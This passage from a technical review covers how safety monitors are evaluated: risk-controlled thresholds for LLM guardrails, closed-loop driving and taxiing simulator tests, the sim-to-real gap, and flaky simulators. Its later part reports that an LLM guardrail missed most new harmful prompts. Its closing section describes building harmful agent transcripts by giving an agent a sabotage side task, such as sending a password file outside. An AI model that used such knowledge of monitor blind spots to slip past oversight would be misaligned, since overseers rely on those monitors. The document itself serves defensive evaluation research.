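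The benchmark's history shows why scrutiny matters. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that, while building the first version, the developers found a series of problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them for version 1.0, and many more problems emerged in the following months. As a compromise, Waibl and colleagues released the BELLS-O datasets to people who request access, which allows outside checks but gives weaker protection against contamination.

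### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Researchers can also use labelled prompts to set a guardrail's threshold so that one of its error rates stays below a chosen limit. Statisticians call this risk control. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied it to monitors that check a language model's output as it appears. A separate model, the verifier, scores the safety of the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. For conversations, the verifier was Llama Guard and the score was its probability that the exchange so far was safe.

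To limit false alarms, engineers collect n conversations that people have labelled safe. For each possible threshold, they count the number k that would trigger an alarm at any step. They then choose the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, at most four may trigger an alarm.

This procedure keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average across the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, but in this example about one set in 20 would produce a monitor with a true false-alarm rate above 9%. A stricter version uses a confidence bound to keep the rate within the limit for, say, 95% of calibration sets. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, for independent cases and a 5% limit, the original procedure needs at least 19 safe conversations and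 the stricter version at least 59.

The count covers whole conversations because a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks.

Engineers can limit the miss rate in the same way, using conversations labelled unsafe and choosing the lowest threshold that satisfies the formula. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 unsafe conversations for the average guarantee, or 299 for the stricter one with 95% confidence. Even when one error rate is guaranteed, the other may still be too high.

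In the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, both versions kept false alarms within the limits, but the share of harmful output they caught depended on the verifier. The monitor based on Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a dataset where testers had tried to provoke harmful answers. On another dataset, a monitor whose verifier was trained on examples from that dataset caught nearly all the harmful output. Calibration makes the error rate predictable but cannot add information missing from the verifier's score.

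The guarantee holds only if the calibration conversations are exchangeable with those in operation, meaning that shuffling the two groups together would make no statistical difference. The stricter version of the guarantee also requires the conversations to be independent. Both conditions can fail when the users, the policy or the monitored model changes. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on monitors that read an agent's internal activations, but measured a rate of 18.7–20.0% on the test cases.

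Young's results show how much public prompts can understate a monitor's miss rate. Validating Qwen3Guard-8B on the harmful public prompts could have bounded its miss rate at about 12% for prompts from those collections, but the monitor missed 64–71% of the new prompts. A bound on the false-alarm rate is easier to maintain, because it depends only on harmless conversations, and ordinary users, unlike attackers, have no reason to adapt to the monitor.

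## What do driving and flight simulators add to recorded data?

Unlike a recording, a simulator can let an alarm brake the car and then calculate what happens next. Simulators can also supply accidents, which most recordings lack. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Stocco and colleagues, explains that its tests of the SelfOracle monitor could not use existing public driving images because they show no crashes or cars leaving the road. A simulator can produce hundreds of crashes in a few hours, and testers can replay each one with a different monitor.

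### Running the same trip twice

A closed-loop test usually has five steps:

1. Define a scenario: the road, the weather, the starting positions and speeds, and what the other road users will do.
2. Choose a fault to inject, such as a camera image that darkens over five seconds.
3. Fix the random seed, the number from which the simulator derives its random choices, and run the trip without the monitor.
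4. Run the trip again with the same seed, the same fault and the monitor switched on.
5. Compare the two outcomes, then repeat with other seeds and scenarios.

Testers can introduce faults in a sensor, the surroundings or the monitored system. Ferreira and colleagues list sensor defects, such as shifted pixels, and familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter clothes when the detector was trained on summer images.

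Suppose testers run 1,000 such pairs and get these (invented) results:

| | Safe with monitor | Crash with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without monitor | 930 | 10 |
| Crash without monitor | 45 | 15 |

The monitor prevented 45 of 60 crashes, so its coverage is 75%. It also caused ten crashes on trips that would have ended safely. Testers who compared only the totals would see crashes fall from 60 to 25 and miss the ten it caused.

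Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. The crash rate fell by 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 trips and the same crash rates, the margin would be about 1.8 points, and each set would need 50% more trips to match the paired test's precision.

The two trips in a pair should be identical until the first alarm, and testers can check this. If the trips differ earlier, perhaps because the computer was busier during one of them, the monitor may not be the cause of a difference in outcome. The trips are supposed to diverge after the alarm, but a shared random seed can introduce differences that the alarm did not cause. If one driver reacts to the braking car by making an extra random choice, every later driver may draw a different random number. Testers can avoid this by giving each road user a separate random sequence.

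### What CARLA and X-Plane model

CARLA models towns with roads, traffic, pedestrians, weather and daylight. It calculates how the car moves and generates the camera images and lidar measurements that the car's software would receive. Testers can feed this simulated sensor data to the software or supply the true positions of all objects instead. The second option is faster, but a system that receives true positions cannot overlook a pedestrian, so it cannot be used to test whether a monitor detects perception errors. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) used simulated sensor data to test a monitor for Apollo, an open-source driving system from Baidu. They note that some earlier studies of driving systems bypassed perception.

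X-Plane is a flight simulator that pilots also use for training. It models aircraft, airports, weather and time of day. Several monitor studies use it to simulate taxiing, in which a neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) set a limit on each value and measured both at every time step.

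In many of its simulations, the taxiing system followed an imaginary centreline that ran parallel to the real one, more than 5 metres to the side. A monitor that checked only for jerky steering or inconsistent estimates might well have missed this error, because an aircraft following the wrong line can taxi smoothly. The testers could detect it because a simulator gives the aircraft's true position, which is much harder to obtain from recorded images alone.

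### Predicting crashes without preventing them

Many simulator studies produce crashes, save the data and check afterwards whether the monitor would have raised an alarm in time. They do not use the closed loop to test the monitor.

Stocco and colleagues ran three driving models on three tracks in Udacity's driving simulator. Each model drove each track under eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. One condition matched the training data, and the other seven gradually added darkness, rain, snow, fog, or darkness combined with one of the three kinds of weather. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. For the 77% of failures it predicted, SelfOracle therefore gave enough warning to stop a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, the maximum speed in the tests.

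The study's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving, but its results table gives 4.6% at the same threshold. The rate is per three-second window, so 4.6% means about one false alarm a minute. With altered light or weather, the rate rose to 11.9%. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 0.2% in normal driving and 5.2% in altered conditions, but SelfOracle then predicted only 56% of failures.

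None of these alarms affected the car. Stocco and colleagues assumed that an alarm would immediately start a recovery manoeuvre, but left the manoeuvre itself to future work. They also treated false alarms as uncomfortable for the driver but not dangerous. The design of the scenarios may also have helped the monitor. Its predictions were almost as good when the alarm had to come six seconds before a crash. The researchers suspect this is because the injected conditions worsened smoothly, so signs of trouble appeared long before the crash. A sudden change, such as mud hitting the lens, would give less warning.

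Cheng and colleagues tested a more recent monitor, which reads the messages that Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules exchange. They used two types of scenario. In one, Apollo drives on a highway while six other vehicles follow, overtake and cut in. In the other, Apollo crosses a junction while five vehicles turn or cross in front of it. The monitor produces a risk score 20 times a second, and a time step counts as hazardous if a collision follows within three seconds.

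The researchers set thresholds on separate validation runs, aiming for false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%, and left them unchanged for the test. The table shows the results before any further training. The last three columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Scenario and target | Hazardous time steps caught | Actual false-alarm rate | Collision runs with an alarm | Safe runs with an alarm |
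|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 5% | 48.9% | 7.0% | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| Highway, 1% | 25.0% | 1.9% | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| Junction, 5% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| Junction, 1% | 25.2% | 0.7% | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |

The junction thresholds met their targets, but the highway ones did not. The highway validation set had only 25 runs, which is very few for setting a threshold at 1%. Even at the stricter setting, the monitor raised an alarm in most safe highway runs, because it had more than 400 chances to do so in an average run of about 22 seconds.

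The alarms in all 25 highway collisions are therefore weaker evidence for the monitor than they seem. Half of the first warnings came at least 4.2 seconds before impact, before the three-second period that counts as hazardous. Some of these may have been good early warnings, but the monitor also raised an alarm in 84% of the runs that ended safely, so others were probably false alarms that happened to precede a crash. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about a rival monitor whose alarms in three collision runs all came at safe moments. Letting each alarm brake the car would show which warnings were useful, but the study did not test any intervention.

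The simulator let the researchers generate new training data aimed at the monitor's mistakes. They took runs on which the monitor scored poorly, changed the speeds and timings slightly, ran the new versions and retrained the monitor on them. Six hours of these targeted runs raised the share of hazardous time steps caught at the 5% setting from 48.9% to 56.4% on the highway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the junction. Six hours of randomly chosen runs gave 42.6% and 69.5%. The researchers measured these results on the original test runs, which they had kept separate from the training data. The targeted runs would not have been suitable for measuring error rates, because the search had selected them for being difficult.

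Researchers can also build a simulated scene from a real drive. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) used three-dimensional scenes that NVIDIA software had reconstructed from recordings. A simulated car can leave the recorded path in such a scene, which overcomes one of the main limits of recorded data. The study's driving model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, writes a short explanation before it plans each path, and the monitor checks whether the path matches the explanation.

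In 100 cases with a sound explanation, annotators judged that 7 of the 26 paths that did not match the explanation were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did match. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning sign, although Yu and colleagues report that false alarms were common and that some unsafe paths matched their explanations. They chose scenes to cover many kinds of driving, so the 26% mismatch rate is not an estimate for ordinary roads.

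### Letting the monitor act

Some studies of aircraft taxiing have let the monitor intervene. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the aerospace company Collins. The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, a website for the US research programme that supported the work. The motive was that current methods cannot verify or certify aircraft systems with learned components (*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing*, 2020).

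A neural network steers the aircraft using camera images, while three conventional monitors independently estimate its distance from the centreline. The first uses GPS, the second looks for the painted line with ordinary edge detection, and the third adds up measured accelerations. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A separate component then predicts where the aircraft would come to rest if it braked now, and commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also prevents some unnecessary stops on the runway, and the designers treat avoiding such stops as a separate safety requirement.

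The Collins team deliberately created the fault in the network by limiting its training data. They trained one version only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer shows runs in which the monitors step in and keep the aircraft safe, which establishes that the intervention can work in lighting the network wasn't trained on. But Cofer doesn't report the number of runs or a failure rate, so the demonstration gives no estimate of how often the intervention would work.

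*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) introduced the fault in the camera images instead. An aircraft taxied down a runway in X-Plane 11 and had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline. Between 13 and 19 seconds into the run, the images began to degrade, for example by darkening towards night, and the degradation reached full severity within five seconds. The study reports that over 80% of the cases would have ended in failure if the monitoring system had not intervened.

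However, the testers decided what could go wrong in these runs. The aircraft's speed sensor was always correct, so the runs did not test a sensor fault, even though such a fault could make a planned stop too long.

### A safety case that stops at the simulator

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) goes further than most simulator studies by presenting a complete safety case for part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system. SMIRK is a demonstrator that exists only in simulation. When its radar detects an object ahead, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and an out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the image is unfamiliar. If it is, SMIRK rejects the detection, because braking hard for a pedestrian who isn't there could cause an accident. An alarm from this monitor therefore prevents braking, whereas an alarm from most driving monitors triggers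 it.

The abstract limits the title's general-sounding claim in three ways. The safety case covers the machine-learning component, not the whole vehicle. It applies to a "minimalistic operational design domain", a deliberately small set of driving conditions. And the abstract describes SMIRK as a demonstrator "running in an industry-grade simulator". The argument doesn't depend on a real camera or a real brake, so a company that installed SMIRK in a car could not reuse the safety case without new evidence for each part that the simulator had replaced.

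This wording is a good model for reporting other simulator results because readers can tell exactly which claim the evidence supports and what a later project would have to add. The safety case and software are public, so outsiders can check whether the argument holds even within its limits.

### Sampling rare scenarios

Ordinary simulated driving wastes most of its runs on trips in which nothing happens. In rare-event sampling, testers run dangerous scenarios much more often than they occur in reality, then give each result a weight that corrects for this:

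weight = real frequency / frequency in the test

Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 is dangerous because the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. Testers run 500 dangerous encounters and 500 ordinary ones. They weight each dangerous run by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each ordinary run by 0.999/0.5 = 1.998.

Without the monitor, the car crashes in 250 of the dangerous runs and none of the ordinary ones. With the monitor, it crashes in 50 dangerous runs and again in no ordinary ones. The estimated crash rates per encounter are:

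- without the monitor: 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000
- with the monitor: 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If the testers had drawn encounters at their real frequency, they would have needed about 500,000 runs to see 50 crashes with the monitor.

The estimated crash rate is accurate only if the assumed frequency of pedestrians stepping out is accurate. If they actually step out from behind vans in one encounter in 200, the crash rate with the monitor is 5 in 10,000, five times the estimate. Running more simulations does not reveal this error. With 500 dangerous runs, the 95% interval around the estimate is roughly 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000, which excludes the true rate. With 50,000 such runs, the interval would be ten times narrower and would still exclude it.

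A single crash among the ordinary runs would add about 20 in 10,000 to the estimate, far more than all 50 crashes in the dangerous runs combined, because each ordinary run represents so many real encounters. Even with no crashes in 500 ordinary runs, the 95% upper bound on their crash rate is about 60 in 10,000, and testers would need about 30,000 ordinary runs without a crash to lower it to 1 in 10,000. Rare-event sampling saves runs only if testers have good reasons to think the scenarios they run less often are safe.

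EvoEye's test runs are not weighted to match real traffic. The researchers drew speeds and timings evenly from fixed ranges, and three quarters of the junction runs ended in a collision. That mix is efficient for training and comparing monitors, but the monitor's 94% precision at the stricter junction setting would be much lower in normal traffic, where collisions are rare. Weights could correct for this only if researchers knew how often each combination of speeds and timings occurs on real roads.

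### What the chosen scenarios leave out

Weighting the results cannot correct for a scenario that nobody ran. The junction scenario in *EvoEye* has ten adjustable values, which control the speeds and starting times of the other vehicles. Changing these values would never test a wet road or a cyclist. The runs also covered only a small fraction of the possible combinations of these values. Five possible settings for each value would give almost 10 million combinations, and the researchers' twelve hours of simulation produced 354 junction runs.

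Scenarios chosen to make the monitored system fail also leave out accidents that the monitor's own intervention causes. To find these, testers have to run the monitor on trips that would have been safe without it. They also have to include whatever the intervention could endanger, such as traffic behind a car that brakes suddenly, or an aircraft about to land on the runway where the monitor has stopped a taxiing aircraft.

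The result of a simulator test can depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second brakes hard for a false alarm, and the car behind follows at the same speed with a gap of one second. If both brake equally hard, the second driver must react within that second to avoid a collision. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need another 10 metres. A simulated driver that reacts instantly would never hit the car in front, so the test would record no harm from false alarms.

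Proofs about a monitor can have the same gap. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) build on a safety system for cars that detects obstacles with lidar and can intervene only by making a full stop. They acknowledge that this can substantially reduce performance even when the learned system makes no errors. In their design, the safety system first sends the learned system the constraint its plan violates and requests another plan. It intervenes only if the new plan also fails. Their safety proof assumes that the safety system always has a safe action available. Testers can check this assumption in simulated traffic by searching for situations in which a full stop is unsafe, such as when a truck is following closely.

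A monitor can cause more accidents than it prevents, depending on how common dangerous encounters are. In the pedestrian example, the monitor prevents a crash in 40% of dangerous encounters. Suppose it also causes a rear-end collision in one ordinary encounter in 10,000. If one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, the monitor prevents about 400 crashes per million encounters and causes about 100. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, it prevents about 40 and still causes about 100, so the car is safer without it. The test with 500 ordinary runs would probably not have revealed these collisions, because it had a 95% chance of containing none.

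## How closely do simulator results match the real world?

Simulated crash counts are useful evidence about real roads only if the simulated trips end as real ones would. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. It has several sources, any of which can make a monitor look better or worse than it is.

### Sources of mismatch

Simulated cameras usually produce cleaner images than real ones, with less noise and no sudden glare. If the monitored detector makes fewer errors on clean images, the system looks safer than it is and the monitor has few errors to catch. For a monitor that flags out-of-distribution images, simulator results can understate or overstate the false-alarm rate. If engineers trained the monitor on simulated images, dust on a real lens may set off false alarms that never occurred in the simulator. If they trained it on real photographs,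 it may reject most simulated scenes because they look artificial, which gives it both a high detection rate and a high false-alarm rate in the simulator.

Errors in a simulator's model of vehicle dynamics affect how the simulated car turns, accelerates and stops. If the simulated brakes are too strong, an alarm that would come too late on a real road still prevents the simulated crash. If they are too weak, the simulated car has crashes that a real car would avoid, and the test wrongly counts them as failures of the monitor.

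Simulated drivers who react instantly hide the harm that false alarms cause, and drivers who cannot react at all exaggerate it.

A simulation can also include a scenario, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind vans, more or less often than it occurs in real traffic. Engineers need traffic data to find this error, because comparing simulated runs with real ones cannot reveal it. The error can make a monitor look better or worse overall, but it does not change the share of hazards caught within one type of encounter.

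### A small car and its digital twin

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared simulated and real driving using a 1:16 scale electric car and its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its track. The track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with no other traffic, and the car drove at up to 5 km/h. Three neural networks steered it using camera images. The researchers trained each network once on real images and once on simulated ones, and checked that all six versions could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

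They then distorted the camera images with 19 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, and ran one lap per condition in each environment, which gave 285 matched pairs. Each lap received a severity score, from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for leaving the track permanently in the first sector.

The severity was the same in 165 pairs (58%). It was worse on the real track in 76 (27%) and worse in the simulator in 44 (15%). The published counts also show that the simulator was too optimistic about some faults and slightly too pessimistic about others:

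| Corruption | Pairs | Clean laps in the simulator | Clean laps on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Reduced image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The researchers also tried images deliberately altered to make the network steer wrongly. Of these 36 pairs, 20 had the same severity and the other 16 were worse in the simulator. They conclude that such attacks can be tested in simulation alone, but they tried only one kind of attack, and another might work better on a real car than in the simulator.

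In normal driving, the networks' steering angles showed no statistically significant difference between the simulator and the real world, but the cars' paths did. The real car turned more sharply and corrected itself more often than the simulated one. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have led to the wrong conclusion that the simulator matched reality.

The 58% is not a general figure for simulators. Each condition had only one lap in each environment, so chance variation between laps may explain some of the differences. The real and simulated cars also ran separately trained networks, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the simulator from that of the training images.

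### Predicting real failures from simulated runs

Stocco and colleagues measured each network's uncertainty, which is a useful predictor of failure. They ran each image through the network many times, switching off random parts of the network, and measured how much the steering angle varied. All three networks were more uncertain on the real car than in the simulator, although the difference ranged from negligible to large. An alarm threshold set in the simulator would therefore probably give more false alarms on the real track.

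The study tested whether high average uncertainty on a successful simulated lap could warn that the real car would fail in the same condition. It did not use uncertainty as a runtime monitor. Of the 86 conditions with a successful simulated lap, the real car failed in 25. Uncertainty was above the chosen threshold in 21 of those 25 conditions, and in 21 of the 61 where the real car succeeded.

If engineers had repeated only the high-uncertainty conditions on the real track, they would have run 42 physical tests instead of 86 and saved about 13 hours, but missed four failures. Stocco and colleagues report this as 5%, which is a share of all 86 conditions. Four of the 25 real failures is a miss rate of 16%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5–36%. This rate is low enough for deciding which physical tests to run first, but too high to justify skipping the others when making a safety claim.

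### Separating the effects of images and dynamics

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) uses a similar small car to find out which part of the simulation causes the mismatch. It compares real driving with three alternatives. Full simulation replaces both the car and its sensors. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves but receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, a real car uses its own sensors, and software adds virtual objects to the sensor data.

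The study tested a network that steers from camera images and a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor. Unlike in the earlier study, the same camera network, trained on real images, drove in every setup. Neither system failed on an easy course. The table shows how many runs failed in harder conditions.

| System and conditions | Real | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
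|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |

Full simulation produced failures that did not occur in the real runs in one case and did not reproduce real failures in two. To find the cause, the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight real and all eight simulated runs, so the real failures had come from perception. The full simulation of that course would have contained no perception errors for a monitor to detect, so testers could not have used it to measure the monitor's coverage.

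The simulated car also turned too sharply, with a left-turn radius of 0.98 metres compared with 1.79 metres in reality. Even so, the simulated and real paths were close when perception was removed, which suggests that differences in images matter more than differences in dynamics for this car. The samples are small. If the modular system had been equally likely to fail in both environments, all four failures would have happened in the real world about 4% of the time.

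Mixed reality matched the real-world results best, but it needs a physical car on a track and runs no faster than real time. It therefore can't run thousands of dangerous trips cheaply, which is the main advantage of simulation.

### The same tests in two simulators

If two simulators give different results for the same test, at least one of them is wrong. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a deliberately simple scene in which one pedestrian crosses a straight road from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, position and direction to find collisions and near misses.

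The search produced 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator. The system failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenarios and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios, so the totals were similar. The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator. Only 78 of the 229 PreScan failures (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC, while 212 of the 236 Pro-SiVIC failures (90%) recurred in PreScan.

Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, and 45 because the system now detected the pedestrian. The two simulators therefore differed in how things moved as well as in what the sensors recorded. There were also 38 scenarios that were safe in PreScan but failed in Pro-SiVIC. Only a car speed above about 72 km/h consistently predicted failure in both simulators.

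Agreement would probably be better on ordinary scenarios, because the search picked scenarios that were extreme in one simulator, and some of them would be milder almost anywhere else. But near misses are the cases in which a safety monitor has to work.

Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators, and *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this for lane keeping. It found that two general-purpose simulators together predicted failures better than either did alone, although it checked the predictions against a digital twin, not a physical car. The method gives priority to failures on which both simulators agree. This helps engineers avoid investigating failures that occur only in simulation, but to support a safety claim they should count a failure in either simulator, which gives 267 failures instead of 78 for the 400 PreScan scenarios. Even a scenario that is safe in both simulators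 may be dangerous on a road if both leave out the same thing, such as glare.

### The same test run twice

Simulator tests can also be flaky, meaning that the same test sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each test ten times in CARLA or BeamNG, another driving simulator. They checked up to four requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. The table gives the share of flaky tests for whichever requirement had the most.

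| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, lane keeping only | 1,000 | 1% |

In one test, the car hit a bicycle in one run and avoided it in another. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names physics calculations, image rendering and processes that run at the same time as possible causes. CARLA may also place fewer pedestrians and vehicles in the scene than requested, and it does not record how many it placed, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), so one run may be easier than another without the tester knowing.

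Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) removed the 1–5% that it found. Amini and colleagues argue against discarding them. They watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, when the streets vanished from under the car. The others showed either an unstable controller or small differences between plausible trips. Repeated runs also exposed more failures, with Pylot violating the distance requirement in 66 tests when each was run ten times, compared with 19 when each was run once.

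Flakiness can create false evidence for a monitor in a paired test. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 scenarios end in a crash half the time, with or without the monitor, and that the monitor never raises an alarm. On average, 15 scenarios will end in a crash only without the monitor and 15 only with it, so the monitor will seem to have prevented 15 crashes and caused 15. Testers can measure this effect by running every scenario twice without the monitor and comparing the two sets of results.

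Some simulators avoid the problem. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA but none were in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator. Repeatable results make comparisons easier, but they can still be consistently wrong.

### Simulators rebuilt from recordings

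Several projects from 2026 reconstruct scenes from real drives to make simulated images more realistic. Many use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs in three dimensions and can render it from viewpoints that the original cameras didn't capture. *Cam2Sim* (2026) uses this method to turn real recordings into CARLA scenarios. It reports more realistic driving behaviour than with ordinary simulated images, but only for one camera-based driving model in one urban scenario.

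A reconstruction has no information about surfaces that the original camera never recorded. If the recording shows only the back of a van, the simulator cannot show its front when the simulated car overtakes it. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) generates a complete vehicle from a single view. Adapting an existing generator to real vehicles reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images from 9.8 to 8.0. This measures appearance, so an engineer would still need to know whether a detector or monitor makes the same errors on the generated van as on the real one.

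Other road users in a simulator may also fail to react to the simulated car, even when the images are realistic. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests a driving model in several reconstructed simulators, and in its tests on one of them, AlpaSim, the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If a monitor brakes the simulated car, the vehicle behind it keeps moving as recorded. The monitor may then be penalized for a collision that a human driver in that vehicle would have avoided.

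Reconstruction may therefore narrow the gap between simulated and real images, which caused the most trouble for the small cars, but the evidence is still limited. Reconstruction alone does not correct the vehicle dynamics, how other drivers react or how often scenarios occur.

### Arguing that a simulator is credible

UNECE, the United Nations economic commission whose working groups develop international vehicle regulations, issued its *New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM) Guidelines* (2022). Their approach combines audits, virtual tests, track tests and tests in real conditions, according to the French transport ministry's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (DGITM, 2023). UNECE's draft *ADS* (2024) proposes turning guidelines for automated driving systems into provisions on the credibility of a manufacturer's virtual testing. A driver assistance regulation published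 on EUR-Lex already has an annex on the credibility of virtual testing.

The assessment covers the virtual toolchain, meaning all the models and software that produce a result. An error in any of them can change whether a monitor appears to prevent a crash. To argue that the toolchain is credible, a manufacturer can set the acceptable error in advance, run the same scenarios virtually and physically, analyse the remaining uncertainty and state where the results apply.

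Matched runs are the starting point, but showing that the simulator and the real world rarely disagree takes many real hazards. Suppose engineers stage 60 hazards in both, and the real monitor catches every one that the simulated monitor catches. By the zero-failure formula, the real monitor could still miss hazards that the simulated one catches in up to 5% of cases. Even if a million simulated hazards put the miss rate below 0.1%, the real miss rate could therefore be around 5%. Lowering the limit on disagreement to 1% would take about 300 real hazards, as many as it would take to show a 1% limit on the miss rate by testing the monitor directly.

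Engineers can learn more from each matched run by measuring quantities such as stopping distance and delay. They should set the tolerances beforehand, or they may be tempted to widen them to fit the results. They should also compare several quantities, because errors can cancel out. In the braking tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the simulated car stopped in 0.16 metres and the real one in 0.18, but these distances were close only because the simulated car was travelling about a third more slowly. From the same speed, it would have needed nearly twice the real distance.

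An uncertainty analysis then shows whether the remaining errors could change the conclusion. The braking monitor with a threshold of 0.5 assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s² and brakes when the gap is twice the estimated stopping distance. At 10 m/s, it brakes 14.3 metres from the obstacle. Suppose matched runs show that the real deceleration can be as low as 5 m/s² and the delay as long as 0.4 seconds. In the worst case, the car covers 4 metres during the delay and another 10 while braking, so it stops 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

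The same monitor fails at 5 metres per second because it brakes 3.6 metres from the obstacle, and in the worst case the car needs 4.5 metres to stop. The delay matters more at low speed because the monitor leaves a smaller gap. A simulator with a 0.1-second delay and the assumed deceleration would show the car stopping with more than a metre to spare. In this example, the worst-case analysis supports the monitor only above about 34 km/h. The stated region of validity should include that limit, along with the weather, road surfaces and sensors covered by the matched runs.

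### Should virtual tests be the main evidence?

The case for relying mainly on virtual tests starts from the number of situations an automated vehicle can meet. Stadler, Montanari and colleagues (2022) write in *A Credibility Assessment Approach for Scenario-Based Virtual Testing of Automated Driving Functions* that this "immense test space" is pushing development and testing into virtual environments. Borg and colleagues call road testing expensive, dangerous and ineffective, and present simulation as a feasible complement. The RAND mileage figures support their point about cost, and nobody can ethically stage thousands of near misses with real pedestrians.

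Stocco and colleagues conclude that physical testing is still necessary because some failures appear only on a real vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues also found that simulation could hide failures, and they favour mixed reality as a compromise between realism and scale. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about long simulated tests also applies, since more runs do not make the test equipment more trustworthy.

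The two sides disagree mainly about how far to trust simulator results that no physical test has checked. Virtual tests can reasonably supply most of the runs if physical tests check the errors that matter to the claim. The small-car results suggest choosing some of those physical tests at random from the conditions that did not look doubtful in simulation. Repeating only the doubtful conditions would have missed four real failures among the 44 skipped. Physically testing ten of those 44 at random would have given about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one.

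## What can simulated tasks show about monitors of AI agents?

Testers can reproduce the files, messages and commands a software agent works with more faithfully than they can reproduce a street. They build a simulated office or code repository, let an agent work in it, and compare the monitor's alarms with what the agent did. Agents rarely do serious harm on ordinary tasks, so testers usually have to produce the harmful cases themselves.

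### Constructed transcripts

A transcript is the record of an agent's run, including its messages, tool calls and their results. To produce a harmful transcript, testers typically give an agent a main task, such as repairing a web server, and a harmful side task, such as copying a password file to an outside address. They get harmless transcripts by giving the agent only a main task. Testers then run the monitor on both kinds and count its misses and false alarms.

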